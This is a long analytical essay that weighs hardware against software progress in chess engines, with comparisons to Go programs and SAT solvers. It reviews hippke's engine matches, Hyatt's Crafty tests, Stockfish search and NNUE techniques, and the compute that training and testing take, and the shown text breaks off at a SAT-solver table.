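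Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes per move, and allowing that much time moves the date back another seven years. The resulting date should not be taken literally, because 460 nodes per second is slower than the slowest benchmark and a typical PC of 1986 had too little memory for Stockfish. The choice of thinking time affects these dates much more than an error of 100 points in the ladder, which would shift any of them by only one or two years.

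Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, or some 36 billion in three minutes. That is more than 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs to play at a rating of 2850. This ratio is a poor measure of software progress in general, because Deep Blue's designers chose raw speed over selective search and the two programs do different amounts of work per position. AI Impacts also cautions that winning one match does not prove that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

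Ordinary PC programs are a better basis for measuring the overhang. According to AI Impacts, the first to pass the highest human rating on the SSDF list was Rybka 1.2 in 2006, with 2902 to Kasparov's 2851. The SSDF was then testing on a 1.2 GHz Athlon. If that machine ran Stockfish 8 half as fast as the 2.4 GHz Athlon in hippke's calculation, it would have searched about 70 million nodes in three minutes. Stockfish 8 needs only 100,000 nodes to reach 2902, so the ratio is about 700. The older chip was probably less than half as fast, which would lower the ratio to a few hundred. Both figures fall within hippke's range of two to three orders of magnitude.

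The overhang was smaller on very slow machines. hippke found that the gap between Stockfish 8 and the engines of the day narrowed on hardware closer to the 386 era, and suspected that no future program would extend the overhang much beyond a factor of 1,000. The overhang was also smaller for the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero, which needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3000, twice the compute Stockfish 8 needed.

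### Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute

To test old software on new hardware, hippke first tried Rebel 6.0, a program from the mid-1990s. After it lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, hippke switched to two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. For each year, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* uses a good processor that cost less than $1,000. The i7-4770K from 2013 ran Stockfish at 10 million nodes per second, and the AMD 5950X from 2021 ran it at 78 million, about eight times as fast.

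Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Hardware became only eight times faster in the eight years between them, which added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating. hippke also ran the match the other way round, slowing Stockfish 13 down. The two were level when Stockfish 3 searched 10 million nodes per move and Stockfish 13 searched 375,000, a ratio of about 27. This test had only ten games, but it gave no sign that the result depends on which program's speed is changed, for programs eight years apart.

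hippke then divided the 189 points by the gap between the versions. This gives 50% for the CCRL gap of 379 points and 30% for the 631 points in the developers' self-play tests. The post concludes that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress and software 50 to 70%.

Dividing 189 by 379 uses the wrong denominator for hardware's share of all progress. Both gaps compare the two versions at equal hardware, so they measure software alone, and the result shows how much of the software gap faster hardware could close. Hardware's share of all progress is its gain divided by the sum of the hardware and software gains. The corrected shares below are not in hippke's post.

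| Estimate of the software gain | Software | Hardware | Total | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL ratings | 379 | 189 | 568 | 67% |
| Developers' self-play tests | 631 | 189 | 820 | 77% |
| Compute ratio of 32, at 63 points per doubling | 315 | 189 | 504 | 63% |

The self-play figure is inflated, so the best estimate of software's share is about two thirds. This estimate assumes that Stockfish 13 would gain as much from the faster processor as Stockfish 3 did. Stockfish 13 might gain less, because stronger engines draw more of their games, and software's share would then be slightly higher.

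### Rebel 6 on a modern server

Because Rebel's rating gap could not be calculated from 1,000 straight losses, hippke later rented a server and ran 18 games at a time, with one processor thread and 128 MB of memory for each engine. Neither engine had an opening book or endgame tables. In 1,911 games Rebel won none and drew 18, all as White. The Elo formula gives a gap of 930 points for that score, and hippke reports 941, plus or minus 63.

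To estimate how much hardware and software each contributed, hippke took a rating of 3630 for Stockfish 13 and subtracted 941, which puts Rebel at 2689 on the modern server. In 1996 the SSDF had rated Rebel 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. By this estimate, faster hardware accounts for 274 points of the 1,215-point gain, or 23%, and better software for the other 77%.

The 941-point difference was measured, but the 274-point difference comes from subtracting ratings on two lists with different zero points. The thinking times also gave Rebel far less than 200 times the compute. hippke assumed the 200-fold figure when wondering whether 274 points were too few, and explained the result by diminishing returns.

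The server games allowed 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, or 2.1 seconds per move. At the SSDF's tournament pace, Rebel had 180 seconds per move on the Pentium, about 86 times as long. In the thread on hardware and software that Hull also took part in, Don Dailey timed Rebel on old and new machines and estimated that it ran about 100 times faster on one core of a fast 2010 processor than on a 90 MHz Pentium. At those speeds, Rebel did nearly as much calculation per move on the Pentium as it would have done on the 2010 core in the server games. A newer server core may have raised Rebel's compute by a factor of two to four, but not 200.

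Stockfish also searched fewer nodes than hippke assumed. At 1.5 million nodes per second, it could search about 3 million nodes per move in 2.1 seconds, while the rating of 3630 is for 17.5 million.

The split of 23 to 77 is therefore unreliable, but the match is still useful because it compares a program from the mid-1990s with one from 2021 at roughly the amount of compute the older program had in tournament games. Apart from the effects of memory and modern processor instructions, the 941-point gain came from software. Over about 26 years, that is 36 points a year, close to the 33 to 40 a year on the CCRL lists since 2006.

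hippke concluded from the two splits that the share of progress due to compute falls as the period gets longer, from about 50% over ten years to 22% over 25. After correction, the first figure is about a third and the second has no firm basis, so these matches don't establish this trend.

In a separate test, hippke slowed Stockfish 13 down until it played at Rebel's level. Rebel had 21 seconds per move on a laptop and Stockfish had 0.026 seconds, so Rebel used 800 times as much compute.

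### Two versions of Crafty and a forum dispute

Programmers had debated the same comparison on the TalkChess forum for years before hippke's tests. In 2008 Robert Hyatt, the author of Crafty, argued that hardware had done more than software for playing strength over the previous twenty years. Charles Roberson replied that better pruning had cut the growth in work per ply from a factor of 4 in the early 1990s to 2, which at 20 plies saves a factor of 4²⁰/2²⁰, or about a million. Blass agreed with Roberson's conclusion but not with the calculation, because a program that prunes more plays worse at the same nominal depth.

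Dailey sided with Hyatt at first. He thought a programmer who took 2008's knowledge back in time could gain no more than people at the time would get by waiting a couple of years for faster computers. Blass proposed a match to settle the disagreement, between Rybka 3 on 2000 hardware and any program from 2000 on 2008 hardware.

Hyatt's early evidence came from switching off individual techniques in Crafty. A poster called michiguel objected that this measured how much two techniques were worth as they stood in 2008, and asked for a comparison of whole versions on old and new machines. Hyatt ran part of that experiment and published it in *Final results* in 2010, under the forum name bob.

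Crafty 10.18, from 1995, and Crafty 23.4, from 2010, played the same opponents on the same modern machines, with 30,000 games in each run. The new version scored 66% and the old one 22%, a difference of 360 rating points. The old version then played with half its normal time, and then a quarter, while its opponents kept all of theirs. Its rating fell 76 points at the first halving and another 88 at the second.

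Hyatt estimated that faster hardware had added 800 points. He compared a 90 MHz Pentium, on which Crafty searched 20,000 nodes per second, with a six-core i7, on which the same version searched 30 million. He counted the six cores as 4.5, which gave a thousandfold speed-up, or ten doublings. By this estimate, software's share of the progress was 31%.

Michiguel was uneasy about the quarter-speed run, where Crafty scored only 10%. In that range, one percentage point of score corresponds to about 19 rating points, compared with 7 near an even score. With 30,000 games, the sampling error is only about five rating points. The greater doubts are whether the Elo formula holds for such uneven opponents and whether two measured halvings of speed justify estimating a total for ten. Hyatt acknowledged the problem in *Deep Blue vs Rybka* but thought that finding weaker opponents and getting them to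 run was too much work.

By 2010 Dailey had changed his mind. Writing as Don in *Crafty tests show that Software has advanced more*, he used Hyatt's early results to argue that software had contributed more than hardware. Those results showed a gain of 377 points for Crafty, which was no longer among the best engines. Rybka 4 was over 300 points stronger, so Dailey added 300 and credited software with 677 points. At 60 points per doubling of speed, hardware would have had to become about 2,500 times faster to add as much, and Hyatt's highest figure for the speedup was 1,500 times.

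The two positions can be compared by applying Hyatt's ten doublings to both estimates of software progress.

| Software gain since 1995 | Software share at 60 points per doubling | Software share at 80 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 360, Crafty alone | 38% | 31% |
| 660, with Rybka's lead added | 52% | 45% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from whether to count Rybka. Hyatt replied in the same thread that nobody knew where Rybka's lead came from, that Crafty might contain a serious bug or design flaw, and that there was no 1995 version of Rybka to test. These are good reasons not to credit the 300 points to any particular technique, but poor reasons to leave them out, because the original question was how much the best programs had improved. By Hyatt's own account, Crafty was competitive with any program in the mid-1990s, when two copies of it finished third and fourth in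 a world microcomputer championship. If Crafty later fell behind because of a flaw, its progress understates progress in the field.

Kai Laskos had reconciled the positions in much the same way in 2008. He estimated that in about twelve years hardware had added 400 points and software 600 to 700 if Rybka was counted. He also said Hyatt was probably right about Crafty.

The two sides also disagreed about how much faster the machines had become. Hyatt measured a speed-up of about 250 times per core for Crafty, while Dailey measured about 100 times for Rebel. Hyatt had recompiled Crafty for 64-bit processors, and Dailey had run Rebel's old 32-bit program unchanged. The difference is 1.3 doublings of speed, or about 100 rating points, so it matters less than the choice of engine.

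Dailey also objected that a 90 MHz Pentium was not the best machine of 1995, when he was using a much faster DEC Alpha. Hyatt answered that if cost and rarity did not matter, he could choose a Cray supercomputer as the baseline and show no hardware progress. A fixed price limit, as in hippke's later comparison, avoids both extremes.

Hyatt counted better search and evaluation as software, but he counted programming changes that exploit new hardware as hardware. He also did not count dividing a search among several processors as software, because he had solved that problem before 1995. Dailey thought the effort of writing such code was plainly software, and he eventually called a clean separation of hardware and software a "fools errand".

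Hyatt never tested the new Crafty at the old speed. While the first results were coming in, he wrote in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware* that the 1995 version would probably trail by less if every program ran on a 90 MHz Pentium. If so, part of the new version's 360-point lead comes from its adaptation to faster machines, and a tester who upgraded the software before the hardware would attribute even less than 31% of the total gain to software.

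### Why the two directions disagree

Christiano saw the conflict most clearly in a set of unpublished graphs by hippke. They compared Fritz, which won the computer world championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, which Christiano preferred to later versions because it has no neural network. In December 2021 he concluded from the graphs that modern software could have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, and that modern hardware could have won it with the old software at well over 1,000 times less cost. At the 1995 standard of play, hardware had therefore improved much more than software.

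At the 2015 standard of play, however, software looked far more important than hardware, because Christiano found that no practical amount of compute would bring the old programs up to that level.

hippke's published figures roughly reproduce the 1995 result. Scaled from the Pentium 75 benchmark, a 90 MHz Pentium runs Stockfish 8 at about 7,400 nodes per second, or 1.3 million nodes in a three-minute move. Rebel had a rating of 2415 on that machine. Stockfish 8 reaches 2415 with about 16,000 nodes, a factor of 85 fewer. The two ratings come from different lists, but an error of 100 points would change the factor only to about 60 or 115. Over the same period hardware improved by far more. The processor that hippke chose for 2021 runs Stockfish 8 nearly 10,000 times as fast as the Pentium.

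The second conclusion depends on how an old program responds to very large amounts of compute. Rebel trailed Stockfish 13 by 941 points on the server, and the 1995 version of Crafty gained 76 points from the doubling nearest to modern speeds. If Rebel gains as much from its next doubling, the compute it needs to catch up depends almost entirely on how quickly the gains from later doublings shrink.

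| Gain from each further doubling | Doublings needed | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 76 points | 12.4 | about 5,300 |
| Shrinks by 5% each time | 18.8 | about 460,000 |
| Shrinks by 10% each time | Never catches up | None |

In the last row, all future doublings together add only 760 points. This case is realistic because the gain fell by about 10% per doubling over the last four steps of the Houdini 3 ladder, from 93 points to 68. Even so, nobody has run an old engine for long enough to confirm that it stops improving. Crafty's gain per doubling shrank from 88 points to 76 at the speeds Hyatt tested, but two steps are too few to show how the decline would continue. "Cannot reach 2015 strength" is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

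Both of Christiano's conclusions can therefore hold for the same two programs. At a low standard, the old engine still gains strength quickly with extra compute, so it needs only a moderate amount more to keep up. Its gains have nearly levelled off at a high standard, where each further point takes more compute than the last. When Stockfish 13 was slowed down, the compute ratio between it and Rebel was 800. To catch Stockfish at full speed, Rebel would need at least several thousand times the compute, and perhaps no amount would be enough.

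The difference is partly adaptation to faster hardware, since nobody in 1995 had reason to write a program that kept improving at a billion nodes per move. The matches can't show how much comes from adaptation and how much from ideas that would have helped on any machine. This is hardly a problem over shorter periods, and Stockfish 3 could still match a version eight years newer by using 32 times the compute.

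Elo ratings add to the confusion because a moderate compute ratio can produce a very large rating gap on a slow machine. On the 90 MHz Pentium at tournament pace, Stockfish 8 would be rated about 3200 on hippke's ladder, about 800 points above Rebel, even though the two play equally well when Rebel has only 85 times as much compute. The ladder probably understates how much Stockfish gains from each doubling of compute near the top. If Stockfish gained as much per doubling there as Houdini did, its rating on the Pentium would be nearer 3000, still about 600 points above Rebel.

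Giving the new program more time per move can also make up for an old machine's slowness. Stockfish 8 is rated 3302 when it searches 17.5 million nodes per move, which would take the Pentium about 39 minutes.

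## Which techniques supply the software gain, and how much computing went into them

Matches between old and new engines measure the combined effect of everything programmers changed in between. To isolate the effect of one technique, a tester switches it off and plays the weakened engine against the same opponents as before. Robert Hyatt did this with his engine Crafty, and the Stockfish developers have done it with Stockfish.

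### Searching fewer positions

Alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the engine's choice of move. To show that a move is best, the engine must check every alternative for its own side but only one good reply to each. If it always tries the best move first, the number of positions grows 35-fold on one ply and hardly at all on the next. The average growth is √35, or about 5.9-fold per ply, close to Regan's sixfold figure.

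An engine with alpha-beta pruning can therefore search about six plies in the time a full search needs for three. At Belle's 200 points per ply, the extra depth would be worth about 600 points. The benefit grows with compute, from about two extra plies when searching 1,000 positions to almost four when searching a million.

Without good move ordering, most of this saving disappears. Engines usually start with the best move from an earlier, shallower search, then try captures, and then quiet moves that worked well in similar positions. In a test search whose log Hyatt posted in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, Crafty 23.4 needed to try only one move in 91% of the positions where it could stop early.

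Null-move pruning, in which the engine skips its turn and runs a shortened trial search, accepts some risk of error to save more computation. When programmers cut the depth by two plies on top of the skipped turn, the trial search is three plies shorter than the full one. With sixfold growth per ply, it takes 1/216 as much computation. The method fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the position worse and passing would be better. Adelson-Velskiy, Arlazarov and Donskoy already described such a "blank move" in a 1975 paper quoted in *Hardware vs Software*. They accepted the zugzwang errors because their program did not yet play well enough for the errors to matter.

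Late move reductions (LMR) rely on good move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves scores better than expected, the engine searches it again to full depth. Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions* gives the formula that the engine Ethereal uses for quiet moves:

reduction in plies = 0.7844 + ln(depth) × ln(moves played) / 2.4696

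The formula saves more work as the search gets deeper. For the twentieth move, the reduction before rounding is 2.7 plies at depth 5, 3.6 at depth 10 and 4.4 at depth 20.

In Hyatt's test search, Crafty 23.4 reached 19 plies after searching 38.5 million nodes, while the 1995 version, which had no late move reductions, reached 12 plies after 25.8 million. The number of nodes grew by an average factor of 2.5 per ply in the new version and 4.1 in the old one. Hyatt warned that the plies are not equivalent, because the new version skips much more at each depth.

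### What an engine loses without them

In 2008 Hyatt disabled null-move pruning and late move reductions in Crafty 22.9, separately and then together (*Hardware vs Software*). He repeated the test in 2010 with Crafty 23.3 (*value of LMR and null-move*). Each rating below is the average of two runs of about 30,000 games. The opponents differed between the two years, so only ratings in the same column are comparable.

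| Version tested | Crafty 22.9 (2008) | Crafty 23.3 (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Both techniques on | 2637 | 2704 |
| Null move off | 2595 | 2642 |
| Late move reductions off | 2594 | 2587 |
| Both off | 2516 | 2457 |

In 2010 Crafty lost 62 points without the null move, 117 without late move reductions, and 247 without either. The two single losses sum to only 179, which understates what the techniques add together, because each partly makes up for the absence of the other. Averaging over both orders of removal, as with the four-cell table, assigns 96 points to the null move and 151 to late move reductions.

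Hyatt used the 2008 result to argue that hardware had contributed more than software. The two techniques behind it, which he called the biggest search improvements of the previous fifteen years, had together added only about 120 points. Over a slightly shorter period, Crafty had gone from 75,000 nodes per second on a 1996 machine to about 10 million on a quad-core one. That is a factor of 133, or about seven doublings, rather than the "24 or so" Hyatt gave, so the correct figure strengthens his argument.

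However, his comparison leaves out a lot of software. krazyken pointed out that the discussion involved three categories: hardware, named software techniques, and all other software improvements. Hardware clearly contributed more than the named techniques, but it was much less clear that it contributed more than all the software improvements combined.

The value of a technique also changes as programmers improve the rest of the engine. Null-move pruning and late move reductions were worth twice as much to Crafty in 2010 as in 2008. Hyatt had reworked the reductions in the meantime, but he could not explain why null-move pruning had also become more valuable. Crafty already used null-move pruning in 1995, so of the two, only late move reductions can count as a new technique in the 360-point gain between the 1995 and 2010 versions. At 117 points, they would account for about a third of it.

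In Stockfish, too, the gain from a technique depends on the rest of the program. In January 2020, before the engine had a neural network, *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (VandeVondele, 2020) updated the developers' estimates of the gain from individual parts of the search. Each estimate came from 20,000 ten-second games and had a margin of error of 3 points.

- Futility pruning stops the search when the evaluation already exceeds the required score by a safety margin. It was worth about 50 points, up from 30 a year and a half earlier.
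- Shallow-depth pruning skips unpromising moves entirely near the end of a line. It was worth about 200 points, up from 170.

The code for futility pruning had not changed apart from its margins, and VandeVondele concluded that changes elsewhere in the search had made the technique more valuable. Other techniques can also reduce a method's value. Stockfish 1.8 lost only about 50 points without late move reductions, less than half of Crafty's loss, and Hyatt suspected that Stockfish's other search methods were compensating for their absence.

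### Gains that need depth

Null-move pruning is the clearest example of adaptation. Hyatt said that, in his experience in 1995, a reduction of two plies was harmful in searches only four or five plies deep. If the engine skips its turn at the third ply of a five-ply search and cuts two more plies, it looks only two plies ahead and misses most forks and threats of checkmate. Uri Blass objected that an engine that examines checks beyond the stated depth would still see a mate in one, so the damage depends on the program. Hyatt used a reduction of one ply in 1989 and three by 2008.

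But Hyatt also reported that the null move added fewer Elo points as searches got deeper. Both observations can be true if large reductions do harm in very shallow searches, help most at moderate depths, and help less once the search is deep enough to find most tactics anyway. Draws may also hide some of the benefit in deep searches.

Programmers have tried making the null-move reduction depend on depth. Chess Programming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* describes a 2007 test in which Mark Lefler increased the reduction from three plies to four when more than seven plies remained. The change gained about 50 points against the previous version but only about 20 against other engines. Each test had about 100 games, too few to distinguish either gain from zero.

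Programmers disagreed about whether late move reductions help on slow machines. In *Hardware vs Software*, Michael Sherwin guessed that they might hurt. He thought most tactics lie within about 12 plies, so a shallow search with reductions would miss too many of them, while a deeper one would find them anyway. Blass thought an engine with reductions would usually find shallow tactics faster. Neither tested his view on a slow machine.

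Hyatt and Milos Stanisavljevic, in *value of LMR and null-move*, disagreed about whether the benefit of late move reductions increases with thinking time. Stanisavljevic reported that it did, but he had also disabled the null move and used a different engine. Ed Schröder also expected more benefit in longer games. In his test of 100 fifteen-minute games, Stockfish 1.8 beat a copy without the reductions by 37 wins to 7, with 56 draws. This is a gap of 108 Elo points, with an interval from about 65 to 154.

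Hyatt then ran games of 10 minutes plus 10 seconds per move against varied opponents. In the exchange between Schröder and Hyatt, the gap after nearly 2,000 games per version is 63 points, compared with 50 in his fast games. The margins of error are too wide to show that the gap grew. Even a constant Elo gap would suggest adaptation, because extra time adds fewer points in long games. An engine without the reductions would therefore need a larger multiple of its opponent's compute to catch up.

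The gain from whole versions also varied with the time limit. According to *Useful data*, the step from Stockfish 8 to 9 was worth 58 points in ten-second games and 69 in sixty-second games, while the gain from 9 to 10 fell from 71 to 66. Among individual techniques, VandeVondele found that the time limit strongly affected the value of futility pruning but not that of singular extensions, which search a line more deeply when one move is clearly better than the rest.

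Node counts show the savings growing with depth more directly. The table compares single searches from the starting position.

| Depth in plies | Nodes, Stockfish 10 | Nodes, Stockfish 17 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 million | 0.63 million | 7 |
| 30 | 135 million | 6.3 million | 21 |
| 40 | 10 billion | 41 million | 242 |

These ratios exaggerate the gain in strength, since Stockfish 17 searches fewer moves per ply. But they show that its savings are largest at depths no home computer of 1995 could reach.

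Some of this adaptation is deliberate. Next Chess Move's *VVLTC search tune* describes a set of search settings that Stockfish's developers tuned and tested at very long time limits. The largest change made the engine more likely to extend certain lines by three plies, and the developers presumed that this would increase the gain from extra time. A match against an old engine on a slow machine would show little of that improvement.

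### Evaluation, written by hand and trained

Evaluation added more to Crafty's rating than null-move pruning and late move reductions combined. When Hyatt replaced the whole evaluation with a count of material, the rating fell 389 points, from 2650 to 2261. The true loss may be larger, because the weakened version scored only 9%, a range in which Hyatt distrusted Elo estimates, and he thought that strong opponents would make a weak engine's rating too high. Most of the chess knowledge in the evaluation was old. Hyatt had programmed some of it in the 1970s, so the test measures the value of having an evaluation rather than progress since 1995.

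Faster machines also made elaborate evaluations more practical. Vincent Diepeveen recalled that programmers of the early 1990s resisted them because the extra calculation might reduce the search depth by two plies. In tests with Fritz 6, going from five plies to seven added 328 points, while going from ten to twelve added only 185. An evaluation that reduces depth by two plies therefore has to add much more strength on a slow machine to make up for the loss.

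Programmers disagreed about whether tuning the numbers in an existing evaluation counts as a software improvement. krazyken argued that it does, since it is not a hardware improvement. Hyatt replied that it does not, because the program stays the same and only its constants change. The dispute became more important in August 2020, when Stockfish adopted NNUE, an evaluation consisting almost entirely of tuned numbers.

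An NNUE network takes as input which pieces stand on which squares, relative to the king. Each such fact *i* has a list of weights *w*ᵢ, and the first layer adds together the lists for the facts that are true in the current position. When a knight moves, the engine does not need to add everything again:

new sum = old sum − *w*(knight on old square) + *w*(knight on new square)

The program has to recalculate a side's sum only when that side's king moves. A few small layers then turn the sum into a score. According to the Stockfish blog, the same alpha-beta search uses that score.

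The network increases the computing time per node. On the same model of processor, the last version without it examined 2.30 million nodes per second, and a development version from 2023 examined 1.29 million. The more accurate evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. In a tournament at five seconds per side reported in *Useful data*, Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, rated 174 to 217 points above Stockfish 11, depending on the openings. The previous four releases had gained an average of 52 to 60 points each. Stockfish 12 also contained other changes, so the network may not account for the full gain.

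The network also seems to have replaced some stored knowledge, since endgame tables added less than half as much strength to Stockfish 12 as to Stockfish 11.

### A network on a slow processor

Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger network and normally runs on a graphics processor. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke estimates that without one it needed a 200 MHz Pentium to reach a rating of about 3000, twice the compute Stockfish 8 needed, and that it lost more strength than Stockfish as the processor got slower.

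The factor of two agrees with hippke's later ladder. Scaling up the Pentium 75 benchmark suggests that a 200 MHz Pentium would run Stockfish 8 at about 16,500 nodes per second, or 372,000 nodes in 22.5 seconds. On the ladder, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 3000 with about half as many, 185,000 nodes. The comparison assumes 22.5 seconds of thinking time, and hippke does not say which of Leela's networks the test used. A larger network might not have fitted into an old machine's memory.

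A factor of two is a small disadvantage for an engine so poorly suited to the processor. With the finished network, a 200 MHz Pentium would have played above Kasparov's rating of 2850. But nobody could have trained the network on that machine. According to hippke, creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it.

### Test games and training data

Developing Stockfish takes large amounts of compute. Its testing system, Fishtest, uses volunteers' computers to play games between the current version and one with a proposed change. A change normally has to pass in short games and then in longer ones. As results come in, Fishtest compares how well they fit two assumptions, that the change adds nothing or that it adds a small amount of strength. It stops the test when the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 in either direction, so the number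 of games varies. This threshold is the logarithm of 19 and corresponds to a risk of error of about 5% each way.

Small gains take very many games to confirm. In January 2025, Monroe (2025, *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*) adjusted the safety margin for futility pruning. The test took 545,504 short games and 125,994 long ones, and the scores convert to gains of 0.7 and 1.4 points respectively. Two weeks earlier, Xu (2024, *Dev Builds » 20241222-1426*) had changed the late move reductions, and that test took 109,216 short games and 66,918 long ones. At one or two points per change, the gain between Stockfish 18 and 19 requires dozens of changes.

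Monroe's test of one small adjustment would have taken up to 480 days on a single processor core if the games lasted 60 moves and both engines used all their time. According to the Stockfish 16 release note, Fishtest can use tens of thousands of cores, and 10,000 of them could finish the work in about 70 minutes. A 90 MHz Pentium would have needed about 400 years, if a modern core is about 300 times as fast. Testing ideas that end up rejected takes games as well.

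Training the network takes further compute. The network learns from positions scored by engines, and the release note attributes part of the network's accuracy to data from Leela, which Leela's developers had to generate first. Nobody seems to have published the total compute used for this training and testing.

In November 2025, John Kominek wrote in *The future of computer chess* that the Stockfish team builds its engine on what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, although most people run it on desktops, laptops and phones. In his view, the engine would not exist if its developers had only had phones to work with.

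A match on equal hardware leaves out this earlier compute. If an engine gains 200 points from a network, all 200 count as software gain, even though faster machines made the training possible. Crediting them all to hardware would be just as wrong, because somebody had to invent a network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. The gain needed both hardware and software, like the extra points in the four-cell table that appear only when engine and machine both change.

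### What a fair test would hold fixed

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano preferred a version of Stockfish from before August 2020 because knowledge that came from large amounts of machine time could make the returns to human research look much too high. He wanted to leave that knowledge out or at least measure its effect.

The published comparisons depend on which version of Stockfish was used. hippke's estimate for Kasparov's level used Stockfish 8, but the matches against Stockfish 3 and Rebel used Stockfish 13, which has a neural network. In the developers' fast games, Stockfish 13 was 245 points stronger than Stockfish 11 with openings that favour White. If the difference were as large against Rebel, using Stockfish 11 would cut the 941-point gap between Stockfish and Rebel to about 700. The reduction is probably smaller, because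 games between versions of Stockfish tend to exaggerate gains.

Choosing an older version removes the neural network but not the computing that went into tuning and testing. VandeVondele's estimates of January 2020 already came from Fishtest. In 2008 Hyatt had a cluster that could play about 250,000 games in eight hours, and he said it had shown many plausible ideas to be harmful. Before that, programmers lacked this kind of testing, as Tord Romstad's experience shows. When he began promoting late move reductions, most programmers had abandoned the technique years earlier, and most of those he persuaded to try it again told him it did not work.

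A fair test would therefore have to match playing compute and training compute, which here includes all the calculation spent on building, tuning and testing an engine. A team could take the ideas in a current engine but train its network and tune its settings with only as much compute as a chess programmer had in 1995. If, to use invented numbers, the current engine beat a 1995 engine by 900 points on the same machine and the low-compute version beat the 1995 engine by 600, the other 300 points would depend on modern training compute.

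A useful reverse experiment would be to keep the ideas in a 1995 engine and tune all its numbers with modern compute. If this added 200 rating points, faster computers could have produced that gain without any new ideas. Testing all four engines on both an old and a new machine would give eight ratings. These would be enough to calculate the average contribution of the ideas, the training compute and the playing machine across every order in which the three could be changed.

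Even this test would favour the new ideas somewhat. The team on the small budget would already know that late move reductions work and roughly how large they should be, because others had played the games needed to find out. A team in 1995 would have had to spend part of its budget learning this.

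## The same comparison in Go, logic solvers and machine learning

Go programs switched from hand-written knowledge to trained networks before Stockfish did, and the switch had a larger effect in Go. Testers had already measured how much the older Go programs gained from extra compute.

### Go programs before neural networks

Nobody found a good hand-written formula for evaluating Go positions, so the strongest programs of the late 2000s used Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program finishes the game many times with partly random moves, and it runs more of these simulated games, called playouts, on the moves that have won most often. A faster machine can run more playouts in the same time.

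MoGo, an early program of this type, won half its games against GNU Go, a weaker traditional program, when it used a million playouts per game. With eight million, it won 84%. It gained 287 Elo points over three doublings, or 96 per doubling. The individual gains (76, 156 and 54 points) are uneven because MoGo played only 120 to 400 games at each setting.

Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, tested their own program over a wider range, raising Pachi from about 16,000 playouts per move to eight million while its opponent, Fuego, stayed at 550,000. Doubling the playouts added about 100 points in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources, and about 50 at the top. Thompson and colleagues' regression on Go's history works out to 74 points per doubling, between those two values.

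Draws cannot explain why Pachi's gains shrank. Go players usually give one side extra points that include a half point, which prevents ties, and Baudiš and Gailly did the same. Systematic errors in the playouts are a more likely cause. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes a game that a professional considered over at move 12, while Fuego still estimated the chances at about 50% thirty moves later. Two groups of stones were safe against any competent attack but often died in the semi-random playouts. More playouts of the same kind would probably correct such an error only slowly.

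Go's points system also lets testers keep scores informative when one program is far stronger than the other, a problem chess testers met when Rebel lost a thousand games in a row. When Pachi became too strong for Fuego, Baudiš and Gailly gave Fuego a head start of 50.5 points. They repeated the test with 22.5 points, and the curve kept nearly the same shape but shifted by a roughly constant number of Elo points. In chess, time is the only handicap that testers can adjust so finely.

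Pachi's results also show more cleanly than the chess lists that self-play exaggerates gains. Going from one core to two gained Pachi 380 points against itself and 150 against Fuego, a factor of 2.5. Going from two machines to 128 gained 340 points against itself and 200 against Fuego, a factor of 1.7. The factor was also about 1.7 for Stockfish 3 and 13, but the openings and time limits differed in that comparison as well.

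Some of Pachi's techniques helped more on faster machines. One rule directs the search towards moves near the previous move. Without it, Pachi lost 66 points at 20,000 playouts per move and 121 at 250,000. Another technique, which favours intersections whose ownership tends to decide the game, helped less as playouts increased. It added up to 69 points (±32) at about 5,000 playouts per move, but only about 10 at 250,000.

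### Networks in place of playouts

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced much of this simulation with neural networks. Without search, its networks played about as well as the best earlier programs did with thousands of playouts. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a gap of about 1,080 Elo points. The hardware was unequal, because AlphaGo ran its networks on graphics processors and its opponents used none.

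Programs with neural networks still gained from more thinking time. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), on an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, reports a gain of about 200 points for each doubling of playouts, even with the finished network. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played the commercial program Crazy Stone against itself, giving one copy 10 seconds per move and the other 5. The copy with more time gained 168 points on a phone and 147 on a PC that was 10 to 12 times as fast. With only 80 games on each device, the intervals run from about 90 to 267 points on the phone and 70 to 241 on the PC, too wide to show whether the gain shrinks on faster hardware.

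These gains look larger than Pachi's, but the comparison is unfair if they come from self-play, as Laskos's do. Dividing 147 to 200 points by Pachi's self-play inflation factors leaves roughly 60 to 120 points, about what the older programs gained. Networks made Go programs far stronger at a given number of playouts, but they may not have greatly changed how many points a doubling adds.

Later progress reduced the computation needed for training. KataGo, released in 2019, learns by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. Its developer reported that it overtook ELF OpenGo's final network with about a fiftieth of the training computation. A match between the two finished programs would not show this reduction.

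### Old and new SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. For "(A or B) and (not A or B)", setting B to true is enough. Engineers use these solvers to check circuit designs and software, and the formulas can contain millions of variables.

Grace's estimates for logic problems relied on historical records. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran all four pairings of old and new solvers with old and new machines. The old machine was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a Xeon server bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas.

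| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
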